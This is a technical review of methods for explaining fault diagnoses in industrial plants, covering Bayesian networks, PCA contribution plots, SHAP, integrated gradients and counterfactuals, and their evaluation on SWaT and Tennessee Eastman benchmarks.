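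Engineers can also allow for causes missing from the network. Henrion recommends including a leak, an allowance for unlisted causes, because "a Bayes' net is never complete". In the two-valve network, an "other cause" could be given a prior of 0.01, taken from "no fault", and an even chance of opening each valve. It would then be the most probable cause, at 60%, when both valves open. When only the reactor valve opens, it would get just 5%, so it would hardly affect the ordinary diagnoses. The size of the leak matters. Wilhelm and colleagues set theirs at one in ten million, and in one of their test cases the two listed causes of a fault share 99.9% of the probability, so the network could hardly show that something else had caused it.

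Ademujimi and Prabhu estimated the practical effect of leaving causes out of the network. When a backup power unit failed to accept new alarm thresholds, the network built from sensor messages contained only one possible cause, a disconnected temperature sensor. That was the cause in 63.6% of cases. Software problems accounted for 27.3% and a faulty management card for 9.1%, so the network would have been wrong 36.4% of the time. A technician could travel to a distant site with the wrong part and have to order another.

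A readable model can therefore give a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, and its readability helps only if someone inspects the model. An engineer who checks the fouling row will find the 0.05 and can see that the diagnosis depends on a coincidence, because deposits in the reactor jacket don't open the condenser valve. The engineer can then look for something the two valves share and add it to the model.

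Inspecting the network can also correct the expert. Henrion's pathologist had overestimated the value of fungicide in some typical orchards, but accepted the network's lower figure after going through its reasoning in detail.

### When the plant changes

A correct network can become wrong when someone alters the plant. Suppose the condenser gets its own water supply. Warm water at the reactor no longer affects the condenser valve, so the 0.9 in that cell of the table should drop to the background rate of 0.02. If the reactor's supply then warms up, only the reactor valve opens, and the uncorrected network gives warm supply a probability of 4%. Correcting that one number raises the probability to 29%, slightly above that of fouling.

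The repair takes a minute, but someone has to know it is needed. Wilhelm and colleagues observe that companies usually don't update failure-mode tables from operating experience. They propose adding new faults as they appear and re-estimating a part's probabilities once it has failed often enough, perhaps ten times. A serious fault in a chemical plant could take a century to occur ten times. Networks that software generates from a design description are easier to maintain, since an engineer can edit the description and regenerate the network. An opaque model would need new training data from the altered plant, or from a simulator updated to match it.

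Opaque models also need experts. A neural network that learns to name faults needs labelled examples, and someone has to decide what each fault was. Training one on the same incidents would also require the 140 hours of reading repair logs. Experts then have to judge the explanations, as Gravanis and colleagues did for the Tennessee Eastman plant. A fair comparison of labour would include this work.

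However, experts supply different information in a label than in a Bayesian network. An expert who labels data records that the jacket was fouled on a certain day. An engineer who fills in the network's fouling row also specifies that deposits do not affect the condenser valve, and can do so before the jacket has ever fouled.

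## How post-hoc methods explain an opaque diagnosis

A neural network trained on labelled faults has no row of probabilities where an engineer could look up the effect of deposits on the condenser valve. Post-hoc methods test the trained network from outside or trace its calculations backwards. Most produce an attribution, a score for how much each reading contributed to the output. How much an operator can learn from those scores depends on what the network outputs.

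A classifier's output is one of the faults in its training data. When that output is "warm supply", the operator already has a diagnosis and needs the explanation only to show why the network produced it. An anomaly detector learns from normal operation alone and outputs a number that rises when the plant departs from it. Its alarm doesn't identify a fault, so the explanation also has to locate one, which is much harder. Plants often need this kind of explanation because few of them have enough recorded failures to train a classifier.

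Maged and colleagues use an overheating machine tool to show the difference between explaining an alarm and diagnosing its cause. An explanation of the alarm identifies the temperature, but a diagnosis has to find the broken thermostat, bad coolant or clogged nozzle behind it. Agarwal, Tamer and Budman (2021), in *Explainability*, remove this distinction by describing root causes as the input variables most correlated with a fault, which would make the temperature the root cause of the overheating. *Break Trade Relationship between Detection and Diagnosis Performance* describes a detector for chemical processes whose alarm index goes directly into an attribution method, so the attribution scores have to serve as the diagnosis.

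### Contribution plots and smearing

Engineers were explaining alarms long before they used deep networks. Their standard detector is principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces many correlated readings with a few combinations of them. The software first rescales each reading so that its normal average is 0 and its normal standard deviation is 1. It then finds the combinations along which normal readings vary most and keeps a few of them, the principal components. When new readings x arrive, it rebuilds them as well as it can from those components alone. The differences between the readings and the rebuilt values are the residuals r, and the alarm index is the squared prediction error:

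SPE = r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²

The contribution of reading i is simply its own term, rᵢ², and a contribution plot shows these terms as bars.

Suppose the two cooling valves have a correlation of 0.8 in normal operation, because small changes in the supply temperature move both. With one component, the model can only reproduce equal deviations in the two valves. A fouled jacket then opens the reactor valve by 3 standard deviations and leaves the condenser valve at 0. The model's closest reconstruction is 1.5 for each valve, so the residuals are 1.5 and −1.5, and the SPE is 4.5. The plot shows a contribution of 2.25 from each valve even though the condenser valve has not moved, an effect engineers call smearing.

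Warm supply water opens both valves by 3. The model reproduces that pattern exactly, so the SPE is 0. A companion index, Hotelling's T², measures how far the plant has moved along its usual pattern. It reaches 10, which exceeds its 99% alarm limit of 6.6, and each valve contributes 5. Each fault therefore produces two equal bars, and an operator can tell the faults apart only by which index exceeded its limit.

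Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues, in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, trace smearing to the compression itself. Reducing the readings to a few components and expanding them again mixes faulty readings with healthy ones. The mixing tends to be strongest between readings that normally move together, and it also depends on how many components the engineer keeps. They advise using contributions only when the components have a clear physical meaning, and then looking at which component has moved. That works for the two valves, where the component stands for the supply temperature, but they add that components in process data seldom have such a clear meaning.

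Smearing can also give a healthy reading the largest contribution. Alcala and Qin prove this in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* with three readings linked by a single relationship. To put numbers on their example, suppose the relationship gives the readings weights of 0.8, 0.48 and 0.36, and only the third sensor is wrong, by 5 units. The contributions are then 2.07, 0.75 and 0.42, so the faulty sensor ranks last. A larger error would not change the ranking, because all three contributions grow in proportion.

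Alcala and Qin's remedy is to calculate how far the SPE would fall if one reading could change freely while the others stayed fixed. This drop is the reconstruction-based contribution, rᵢ²/mᵢ, where mᵢ is the residual that a one-unit change in reading i leaves in that same reading. They prove that if one sensor is wrong and all the other readings are exactly normal, no healthy reading can score higher than the faulty one.

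However, the proof does not rule out ties. When only one relationship has broken, adjusting any of its readings repairs it equally well, so those readings get the same score. In the paper's own three-reading example, all three scores are 3.24, and with the fouled jacket, both valves score 4.5.

Reconstruction-based contributions do help when there are more readings. Alcala and Qin simulated 2,000 single-sensor faults in a process with six readings. Among the faults that the SPE detected, its ordinary contributions picked the right sensor in 78.3% of cases and the reconstruction-based ones in 90.9%. For an index that combines the SPE with T², the figures were 95.3% and 97.9%. When two sensors failed at once, Van den Kerkhof and colleagues found that ordinary SPE contributions identified them correctly in at most 7% of cases. Picking the readings furthest from their averages worked much better.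 *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation* (2020) reports a simulation with 15 variables in which reconstruction found the biased sensor but also gave high scores to four healthy ones.

Feedback undermines the guarantee for a different reason, because a control loop usually carries a sensor fault into other readings. Once the cooled reactor has settled, a biased thermometer reads normal and the entire deviation appears in the healthy valve, so neither reconstruction nor picking the largest deviation will find the thermometer.

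Newer tools still use contribution plots. *FaultExplainer* (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2024) combines PCA detection on the Tennessee Eastman Process with a language model, and also identifies the top contributing variables. A fluent paragraph about smeared contributions would probably convince more operators than a bar chart, but it would be no better founded.

### Shapley values

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) works on any model. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the idea from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP divides the model's output among the readings in the same way.

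The calculation starts with no readings known, when the best guess at the output is the model's average output. That average is SHAP's baseline. The software then reveals the readings one at a time and notes how much each one changes the expected output. Since the change can depend on which readings came earlier, it averages over every possible order. For M readings, the score of reading i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

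where the sum runs over every set S of other readings, |S| is the number of readings in the set, and v(S) is the expected output when only those readings are known. With two readings a and b, this reduces to

φₐ = ½ [v(a) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(a and b) − v(b)]

Lundberg and Lee prove that among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores and the baseline add up to the output, a missing input scores zero, and a reading's score never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. Computing the scores exactly is impractical for a large plant because the calculation covers every subset of the variables, and 52 variables have about 4.5 quadrillion subsets. In practice, software estimates the scores by sampling some of the subsets or fitting a weighted regression.

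If the model is a weighted sum and the readings are independent, the formula simplifies to the weight times the reading's distance from its average. For example, two models might score warm supply from the deviations of the reactor valve, a, and the condenser valve, b, both with a baseline of 0. Model A computes 0.8a + 0.2b and Model B computes 0.2a + 0.8b.

| Model and fault | Deviations (a, b) | Output | Score of reactor valve | Score of condenser valve |
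|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, warm supply | 3, 3 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| B, warm supply | 3, 3 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| A, fouled jacket | 3, 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| B, fouled jacket | 3, 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

When the supply warms, both models output 3 and both explanations are faithful, but they rank different valves first, even though the plant's condition is the same in the top two rows. If the valves always moved together in the training records, the data gave no reason to prefer one set of weights, and training could have ended with either. "The reactor valve contributed most" then reflects how training went, and an operator would be wrong to read it as a fact about the cooling water.

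Model A also ranks the reactor valve first when the jacket is fouled, so two causes that need different repairs share a top variable. The full list of scores distinguishes them, since the condenser valve gets 0.6 in one case and 0 in the other, but a display that shows only the top variable hides this difference. A biased thermometer that opens the reactor valve by the same 3 units gives the same scores as fouling, because the model receives the same inputs in both cases and no attribution method can distinguish faults that produce identical inputs.

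The scores also depend on which records the engineer averages. Suppose they come from last month, when slow fouling had already opened the reactor valve by 2. Under Model A, the valve's score during the warm spell falls from 2.4 to 0.8, because the average now includes most of the opening.

Correlated readings raise a further difficulty. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the known readings, which should take correlations into account, but the usual shortcuts treat the readings as independent. If the valves have a correlation of 0.8, learning that a is 3 suggests that b is about 2.4. Accounting for this changes the scores to 1.68 and 1.32 under Model A, and the reverse under Model B, so most of the difference between the models disappears. The condenser valve would still score 1.2 out of 3 under a third model that ignored it completely.

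*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) nevertheless argues for taking correlations into account. It objects that the usual methods feed the detector combinations of readings far outside the data it was trained on, and that operators often find the resulting explanations implausible. The objection is fair for many combinations, but a wide-open reactor valve beside an undisturbed condenser valve is also rare in normal records, and it is exactly what fouling looks like. I think an engineer who wants to know which readings the network uses should prefer the version that treats readings as independent, and check separately whether the combinations could occur.

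Engineers also use attributions to discard readings. In *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes*, a model with as few as 10 of the 52 Tennessee Eastman variables matched or beat one with all of them. Agarwal and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output score back through its layers to the inputs. They remove readings that score below a threshold, initially 1% of the highest score, and retrain the network, repeating both steps as long as accuracy holds up. This can improve accuracy on the faults in the data, but it could also remove the condenser valve reading from a network trained only on warm supply, and the network would need that reading to learn to recognise fouling.

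### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast a model's output changes when one input changes slightly. It fails as an attribution when the output has levelled off. For example, if a valve's position has already raised a network's predicted fault probability to 1, moving the valve a little further doesn't change the output, so the valve scores zero even though its position led to the diagnosis.

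Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by adding up gradients over the whole way from a baseline to the actual readings. The software moves all the readings in a straight line from the baseline x′ to their present values x, and the score of reading i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average gradient for reading i along the line)

The scores add up to the difference between the outputs at x and at the baseline. The method takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations, far fewer than exact Shapley values need, but the software must be able to calculate the gradients.

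For a weighted sum, the gradient is the same everywhere, so integrated gradients give Model A's valves 2.4 and 0.6, just as SHAP does. The methods can differ when readings interact. A score for warm supply might sensibly equal the smaller of the two valves' deviations, because both valves have to open. Suppose the reactor valve has moved by 1 and the condenser valve by 3, so the score is 1. All along the line from zero to these readings, the reactor valve has the smaller deviation and alone determines the score, so integrated gradients give it the full 1. Shapley values give each valve ½, since neither can raise the score without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function and concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

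Both methods come with proofs of uniqueness, which can make them sound more authoritative than they are. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients, and they prove four new versions. Such a theorem shows that only one method in a certain class meets a list of requirements, none of which concerns the plant.

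The user has to choose the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that the network scores near zero, such as a black image for a network that recognises photographs. Average normal operation is the obvious choice for a plant, but many plants have several normal states. A reactor that runs at either full or half load may never run at the average of the two.

Changing the baseline can even create or remove smearing. In *ABIGX*, Zhuo and colleagues prove that ordinary contribution plots are integrated gradients of the SPE with a particular baseline, the nearest set of readings with no residuals. For the fouled jacket, that baseline is a plant with both valves open by 1.5, and each valve scores 2.25. If the alarm and readings stay the same but the baseline is the normal plant, with both valves at 0, the reactor valve scores 4.5 and the condenser valve 0. SHAP with this baseline gives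 the same scores. The condenser valve scores above 0 in the contribution plot because the plot compares the fouled plant with one in which that valve is open.

Zhuo and colleagues also describe a kind of smearing specific to classifiers. A classifier must distinguish faults from one another as well as from normal operation, so it gives weight to readings that the present fault doesn't affect. They work out the weights for an idealised case in which each fault disturbs one variable. With 14 faults, the disturbed variable gets a weight of about 0.52 and each of the other thirteen about −0.04. If the scores are plain gradients, the thirteen together receive 93% as much as the disturbed variable. Integrated gradients reduce this to about 15% for a fault five times the size of the noise, because the undisturbed readings have hardly moved from the baseline.

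Their own method, ABIGX, lowers it further by choosing a different starting point. It alters the faulty readings by a limited amount to bring the network's internal representation of them as close as possible to that of normal operation, then integrates gradients from there. For disturbance 6, the loss of feed A, the line from an ordinary normal sample passed through a region where the network predicted other faults, and gradients there were unrelated to the valve for feed A. ABIGX gave that valve a higher score than integrated gradients did. Zhuo and colleagues also put the faulty readings back into a normal sample in order of score and measured how quickly the network's confidence in the fault returned. Integrated gradients scored 0.886 and ABIGX 0.890, so both reflect the network's behaviour closely. Against the agreed root variables, integrated gradients scored 0.415 and ABIGX 0.557,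 where random scores would average 0.5.

I doubt that all of this smearing is an error. When only the reactor valve opens, the undisturbed condenser valve rules out warm supply, and a good classifier would use this. Integrated gradients multiply each score by the reading's distance from the baseline, so with a normal baseline, a reading that hasn't moved always scores zero. That is right for Zhuo and colleagues, who want to explain why a sample counts as faulty, but an engineer who asks why the network diagnosed fouling rather than warm supply needs to know that the condenser valve didn't move.

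### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation can answer that question. It states a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output, an approach that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed for automated decisions about people. The software searches for

the x′ closest to x for which the model gives a different output

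so the explanation takes its comparison point from the model's own decision boundary. If Model A sounds an alarm above a score of 1, one counterfactual for the warm supply is "no alarm if the reactor valve had been open by 0.5 instead of 3". Doing the same through the condenser valve alone would mean closing it to 7 standard deviations below normal. For Model B the valves trade places.

Attributions usually compare the plant with normal operation, but a counterfactual can target another fault. *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) uses two counterfactuals for each event. One explains the alarm, and the other describes what would have to be added to it for the diagnosis to change, for example from a sensor fault to a leak. For the fouled jacket, the second could be "if the condenser valve had opened too, the diagnosis would have been warm supply". This includes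 the evidence that integrated gradients leave out, and an operator can check it against the condenser.

When a counterfactual explains an anomaly detector's output, someone still has to interpret the change it makes to the signals. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes an industrial data set in which one signal went flat and stopped following another. The counterfactual altered the flat signal, and people who knew the equipment concluded that its sensor had broken. In another case the explanation indicated excessive vibration, which the engineers knew often comes from an unbalanced rotor.

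The closest change can also be misleading. *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* acknowledges that its method cannot guarantee plausible solutions. Alcala and Qin's reconstruction is a search of this kind, since it adjusts one reading until the alarm index is as low as possible. Zhuo and colleagues prove that it solves the same problem as an adversarial attack, a small alteration designed to fool a model. A counterfactual may therefore exploit a quirk of the model and have nothing to do with the fault. *One Explanation to Rule them All* (2022) studied several models monitoring one water network and found that separate counterfactuals for each model nearly always pointed to the same wrong sensor. The paper proposes searching for a single change that would have silenced every alarm.

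Even a plausible counterfactual is not a repair instruction. It may be true that the detector would not have raised an alarm if the reactor valve had stayed at its usual position, but forcing the valve back while the supply is warm would overheat the reactor.

Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, point out a problem with explaining another kind of detector, which predicts a measurement and sounds an alarm when the actual value differs. Suppose a model uses the heat of reaction and the reactor temperature to predict a cooling flow of 10 kilograms per second, and the meter shows 12.5. SHAP and integrated gradients explain why the model predicted 10, but the operator wants to know why the flow is 12.5. Subtracting the measured value from the prediction first doesn't help.

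Idé and Abe instead look for the correction to the inputs that would make the measured value most likely. A flow of 12.5 would be normal under the cooling equation if the reaction were producing 900 kilowatts instead of 840. An engineer can check the 840 figure, and if it is right, the cause must be something that isn't an input to the model, such as the supply temperature.

All of these methods compare the present readings with something else, and an operator needs to know what it is before reading the scores:

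| Method | What it compares the readings with |
|---|---|
| Contribution plot (SPE) | The nearest readings that fit the normal correlations |
| Reconstruction-based contribution | The same readings with one of them freely adjusted |
| SHAP | The model's average output over a chosen set of records |
| Integrated gradients | One reference set of readings that the user chooses |
| ABIGX | The faulty readings, altered to look more normal to the model |
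| Counterfactual explanation | The nearest readings that would change the output |

### SHAP and integrated gradients on the same network

Gravanis and colleagues applied both methods to a single LSTM classifier, so any disagreement comes from the explanations and not from the model. The classifier takes in 53 Tennessee Eastman variables, including the stirrer speed, which many data sets leave out. They wanted to know whether the two methods would agree on which variables were important, and whether the answers would make sense for a chemical process.

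They averaged each variable's attribution over the first 100 samples after each disturbance began. They then standardised these averages, so that a variable with an average attribution scores 0 and each unit is one standard deviation. This makes the two methods comparable, but a score of 0 no longer means that a variable had no influence, and the sum of the scores is no longer meaningful. With 53 variables, the highest possible score is about 7.1.

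The network recognised disturbances 11 and 8 with 99% accuracy each. Disturbance 11 varies the temperature of the reactor's cooling water at random, and disturbance 8 does the same to the composition of stream 4, a feed of A, B and C. These are the scores that matter most:

| Variable | Fault 11, integrated gradients | Fault 11, SHAP | Fault 8, integrated gradients | Fault 8, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
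| Reactor temperature | 4.34 | 5.74 | −0.39 | 0.93 |
| Reactor cooling-water flow | 5.01 | 4.00 | 1.62 | 0.85 |
| Reactor cooling-water outlet temperature | 2.11 | 0.65 | 6.37 | 1.60 |
| Compressor work | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.18 | 5.04 |
| Separator cooling-water outlet temperature | 0.23 | 0.35 | −0.24 | 2.28 |
| Stripper temperature | 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.27 | −3.19 |

For fault 11, integrated gradients and SHAP agree on the top three variables, and neither gives any other variable a score above 0.4. For fault 8, integrated gradients assign nearly all the importance to the outlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water. SHAP ranks that variable third, well behind the compressor's work, which integrated gradients rate slightly below average. The methods also disagree on faults 12 and 18, which act on the condenser, and on fault 20, whose cause is unknown.

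Gravanis and colleagues preferred SHAP's answer for fault 8 because its top variables deviated more. They expect the largest deviations close to the root cause, with the control system absorbing the disturbance further away. That expectation can fail, as in the cooled reactor, where the controller removes the deviation from the reactor temperature, right beside the fouled jacket, and transfers it to the valve.

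The paper does not discuss SHAP's score of −3.19 for the stripper temperature, although only the compressor's score is further from zero. If averaging preserved the sign, this reading pushed the network away from the correct answer, or at least supported it far less than the average reading did. The stripper temperature has the lowest SHAP score, so a chart of the highest scores would omit it, even though the disturbed feed, stream 4, enters the process at the stripper.

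The experiment cannot show which method describes the network better. Gravanis and colleagues do not state the baseline they used for integrated gradients, and the example of the two valves shows how much the choice of baseline can change the result. A direct test would be to return the compressor's work to its normal value in the fault 8 samples and see whether the network still classifies them as fault 8. Even if the two methods agreed, both could be reflecting a spurious pattern that the network learned from its training data.

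The scores do identify the affected part of the plant fairly well. When feed A fails, both methods highlight the valve that controls feed A, and when the pressure of feed C drops, they highlight the valve on stream 4. But Gravanis and colleagues list seven disturbances that act on the reactor directly, including warm feeds, warm cooling water, a sticking valve and altered heat transfer. For these, the methods repeatedly highlight the three variables that rank highest for fault 11. The reactor's controllers respond to most disturbances through the same few variables, so those variables stand out whatever the cause.

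The network probably tells these faults apart by their patterns over time. A step in the water temperature moves the cooling valve to a new position, where it stays, random variation keeps it moving, and a sticking valve moves in jerks. All three patterns involve the same variables. Averaging each variable's attribution over 100 samples discards the pattern, so the explanation carries less information than the label. An operator who reads "disturbance 14" knows to inspect the cooling valve, but the three highlighted variables only narrow the search to somewhere around the reactor's cooling. An anomaly detector gives no label, so the operator has only the highlighted variables.

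## Whether the highlighted variable is where the fault began

Researchers need cases with an undisputed source to measure how often the highlighted variables include the source of a fault. Many of the Tennessee Eastman disturbances are unsuitable because researchers disagree about which variable is the root cause. The source is clear when researchers deliberately overwrite one sensor's reading or one valve's command in a running plant, because they know which component they changed and when. That component is also among the variables the software ranks.

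Most of this evidence comes from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small but fully working treatment plant in Singapore with 51 recorded sensors and actuators. To give security researchers realistic data, its operators recorded seven days of normal running, then four days in which they occasionally altered components. The plant responded physically, so the effects spread much as they would after an accidental failure.

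The alterations represent only one class of fault, a malfunctioning sensor or actuator. A method that found every one of them could still fail on a fouled jacket, because that fault does not begin in any of the listed variables.

Some studies didn't check their results against the known cause of the fault, even though it was available. In *Causal Disentanglement Learning for Accurate Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025), experts picked the root causes of four SWaT anomalies while looking at the model's scores, and agreed with its top-ranked cause in three. Because the experts could see the scores, their agreement partly reflects how persuasive the scores were. In *Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process*, Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues (2024) simulated a steel mill with four known types of fault, such as extra friction on the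 rolls. They graded explanations on faithfulness, stability, compactness and computing time, but not on whether the explanations pointed towards the fault.

### How often the top variable is right

Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, ran a much larger test on industrial control systems (ICS). They used 156 alterations, with 43 in SWaT, 24 in WADI (a related testbed for water distribution) and 89 in the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. Where operators had altered several components at once, the researchers counted each component separately.

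They built five detectors. Two are statistical methods, AR and PASAD, that model each variable on its own. The other three are neural networks: a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and a GRU, which works much like an LSTM. Each network predicts every variable's next reading from the previous 50 and raises an alarm when the total error is too large.

The simplest way to explain such an alarm is to list the variables in order of their individual errors. Earlier researchers had reported that the top few variables on such a list included the altered component in eight of ten SWaT cases. On the larger set, the lists did much worse:

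| Detector | Alterations detected | Altered component first | In top five | In top ten | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

A random guess would pick the right variable about 2% of the time in SWaT, so 39% is far better than chance. But an operator who checked the top-ranked variable first would still start in the wrong place at least six times in ten.

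Fung and colleagues calculate the average rank by dividing the altered component's place in each list by the number of variables in the plant, then averaging over all cases. For example, places 1, 5 and 24 in lists of 50 give 0.02, 0.10 and 0.48, for an average rank of 0.20. Lower is better, and a random order scores about 0.5. The measure accounts for differences in plant size, but it doesn't show how uneven the results are. The CNN's average of 0.187 includes both the 39% of cases in which the altered component came first and the 32% in which it ranked below the top ten.

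Fung and colleagues then tried eight attribution methods on the neural networks and kept SHAP, LEMNA and saliency maps, which did best in a preliminary test. LEMNA makes many small changes to the input and fits a mixture of simple models to the network's responses. A saliency map multiplies each input by the gradient of the error. At the moment of the alarm, the plain error list beat all three on every network. With the CNN, its average rank was 0.187, against 0.224 for SHAP, 0.246 for LEMNA and 0.257 for the saliency map.

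This was a surprise, because the attribution methods had mostly beaten the error list in the preliminary test. In that test, the researchers changed one input and left the others matching the network's predictions. With the CNN for SWaT, SHAP ranked the changed variable 2.6th on average, and the error list ranked it 16.4th. So SHAP can trace a bad prediction to a bad input when nothing else changes, but in a running plant the other variables react.

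The preliminary test also shows what an attribution method could add. Suppose the cooled reactor's thermometer suddenly reads four degrees high. A network that has learned how the plant normally behaves will predict warmer water leaving the jacket. The water is no warmer, so the largest error may be in the outlet temperature, and the error list would then point to a healthy instrument. Fung and colleagues apply SHAP to the prediction with the largest error. Here, that could trace the error back to the thermometer's false reading, but only if that reading was in the network's input data.

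### Why the moment of the alarm matters

The networks take the last 50 readings of every variable as input. If the alarm sounds five steps after the thermometer goes wrong, 45 of those readings are normal and the attribution method has little data from the fault to use. If it sounds after 60 steps, all 50 readings come from after the fault began, and most of the plant has not yet reacted. If it sounds much later, the controller has brought the thermometer's reading back to 80 °C and the visible deviation is in the cooling valve.

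In one case, a chemical sensor in SWaT, AIT504, was altered, but the GRU's error for that sensor was too small to set off the alarm. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, when the rest of the plant had responded. *DARTs* (2025) describes similar behaviour with a different detector, where the anomaly score of AIT504 stayed fairly stable while the scores of connected sensors rose. The paper defines the root cause as the whole group of variables through which the anomaly spreads, which makes the result look better than it would to someone searching for the faulty instrument. In *GCAD* (2025), operators had altered dosing pumps, and two chemical sensors showed large deviations.

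Few alarms came at a good moment. Across the three networks, 146 of the 302 detections came within 50 steps of the start and 125 came after 100 steps or more, which leaves 31 in between. For the CNN, the average ranks at the alarm were:

| Alarm after the start | Cases | Error list | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 steps | 52 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.279 | 0.388 |
| 50 to 99 steps | 10 | 0.228 | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.122 |
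| 100 steps or more | 41 | 0.095 | 0.225 | 0.182 | 0.096 |

The results for SHAP and the saliency map fit the explanation well, since both did best in the middle row, but LEMNA and the error list did best on the latest alarms, which doesn't fit. The table can't confirm or rule out the explanation, because the rows contain different alterations and the middle one has only ten cases. It does suggest that alarms in the first 50 steps are the bigger problem, at least for LEMNA.

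A fairer comparison uses the same alterations at two different times. Fung and colleagues moved the window so that it began when the alteration did. LEMNA's average rank improved from 0.246 to 0.112 with the CNN, from 0.242 to 0.083 with the GRU and from 0.236 to 0.107 with the LSTM. In a plant with 51 variables, the CNN improvement is a move from about 13th place to about 6th. SHAP and the saliency map also improved, but only to roughly the level of the error list. The paper concludes that attribution methods in general beat the error list when the window starts with the anomaly, but its figures clearly support this only for LEMNA.

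Operators don't know when a fault began, so they can't get this improvement directly, but waiting might recover some of it. When the researchers left out every alarm from the first 50 steps, all the methods improved, and LEMNA reached 0.101 with the CNN. That figure covers only the cases with later alarms, so it doesn't prove that waiting would have improved the explanations for the others. If the plant can safely wait a minute, an operator can let the window fill before reading the explanation.

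Engineers can also search recorded data after an incident and try different starting times. LEMNA located alterations that the CNN had missed about as well as those the CNN had detected, with an average rank of 0.106 for the missed ones. The error list's average rank for these was worse, at 0.334, as expected, since errors too small to raise an alarm are also poor evidence of where the trouble is.

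### Sensors, valves and slow drifts

The type of component mattered as much as the timing. These are the CNN's average ranks with the window starting at the true onset:

| Method | Sensors | Continuous actuators | On/off actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error list | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.330 |
| SHAP | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.275 |
| LEMNA | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.291 |

The attribution methods are very good at finding a valve that can take any position and poor at finding one that is only open or shut. Fung and colleagues suggest this is because the methods treat "open" and "shut" as points on a continuous scale. The type of plant may also contribute, since the water plants have many on/off pumps and valves while the simulated chemical plant uses continuous ones. The last two columns therefore partly compare a simulation with real equipment.

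Because the methods fail on different components, the researchers combined them. They rescaled the error, the saliency score and the LEMNA score to a common range, then added them up:

score = error + β × (saliency + LEMNA)

β is 1 for sensors and larger for actuators, because the error list is weak for actuators. The best value for actuators was between 1.5 and 3.25 in all three plants. The combination beat each of its parts over most of the period examined, and did best with β at 2.5 and a delay of 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. The researchers chose these settings on the same alterations they used for scoring, so the combination might do slightly worse on a new plant.

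Most of the alterations in the public data were large and sudden, which makes them easier to locate than many ordinary faults. Fung and colleagues also simulated sensors that drifted gradually to the same false value. In the five cases that all three networks detected, the CNN took about 1,230 seconds on average to raise the alarm, compared with 200 for a sudden change. LEMNA's average rank at the alarm worsened from 0.117 to 0.551, no better than a random order, while the error list's worsened only from 0.075 to 0.147. Five cases are very few, but many real sensors fail by drifting gradually, and deposits also build up slowly. A plant that adopted LEMNA because of its results on sudden changes could find that it fails on gradual faults, which are more common.

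### Newer methods on the same plant

A weakness in SWaT affects all of these comparisons. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) set a limit that 99% of the normal training data stayed under. For four of their five detectors, around 80% of the normal periods in the four test days exceeded it. Evidently, either the plant had changed between the two recordings or the detectors were too sensitive to harmless differences. In both cases, many variables have large errors before anyone alters anything, and some of them may rank above the altered component for unrelated reasons.

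*ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) introduces a new way to calculate Shapley values for time series. The paper's detector takes in ten seconds of data, or 690 numbers. Ordinary SHAP scores each number separately, then adds up the scores for each component. ShaTS groups all of a component's readings first and calculates one score for the group. It ranked an altered component first in 14 of 21 detected cases, compared with 6 for ordinary SHAP. It also identified the right stage, out of the plant's six, in 19 cases, compared with 8 for SHAP.

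Some of ShaTS's mistakes look like the ones in the cooled reactor. When operators altered the inlet valve of the raw-water tank, ShaTS ranked the tank's level first and the flow meter second. Other mistakes are harder to excuse, such as when it gave 88% of the score to pump P102 although operators had altered another pump in the same stage (P101) and a level sensor elsewhere.

To score a sensor, conditional attribution searches the normal records for the three moments when the readings from all the other sensors were most similar to those during the anomaly. It replaces the sensor's readings with those from each of these moments and measures how far the anomaly score falls. A large fall means that the sensor's behaviour was unusual given the other sensors' readings. The search uses a compressed version of the data because distances between windows of raw readings from 51 variables are unreliable.

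*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* tests this on 36 SWaT cases by measuring the share of altered components that appear in the top three. The better of the method's two versions found 53.7%, compared with 39.3% for ShaTS and 5.5% for ordinary SHAP. Picking three of the 51 variables at random would find an altered one 5.9% of the time, so SHAP was no better than guessing in this set-up.

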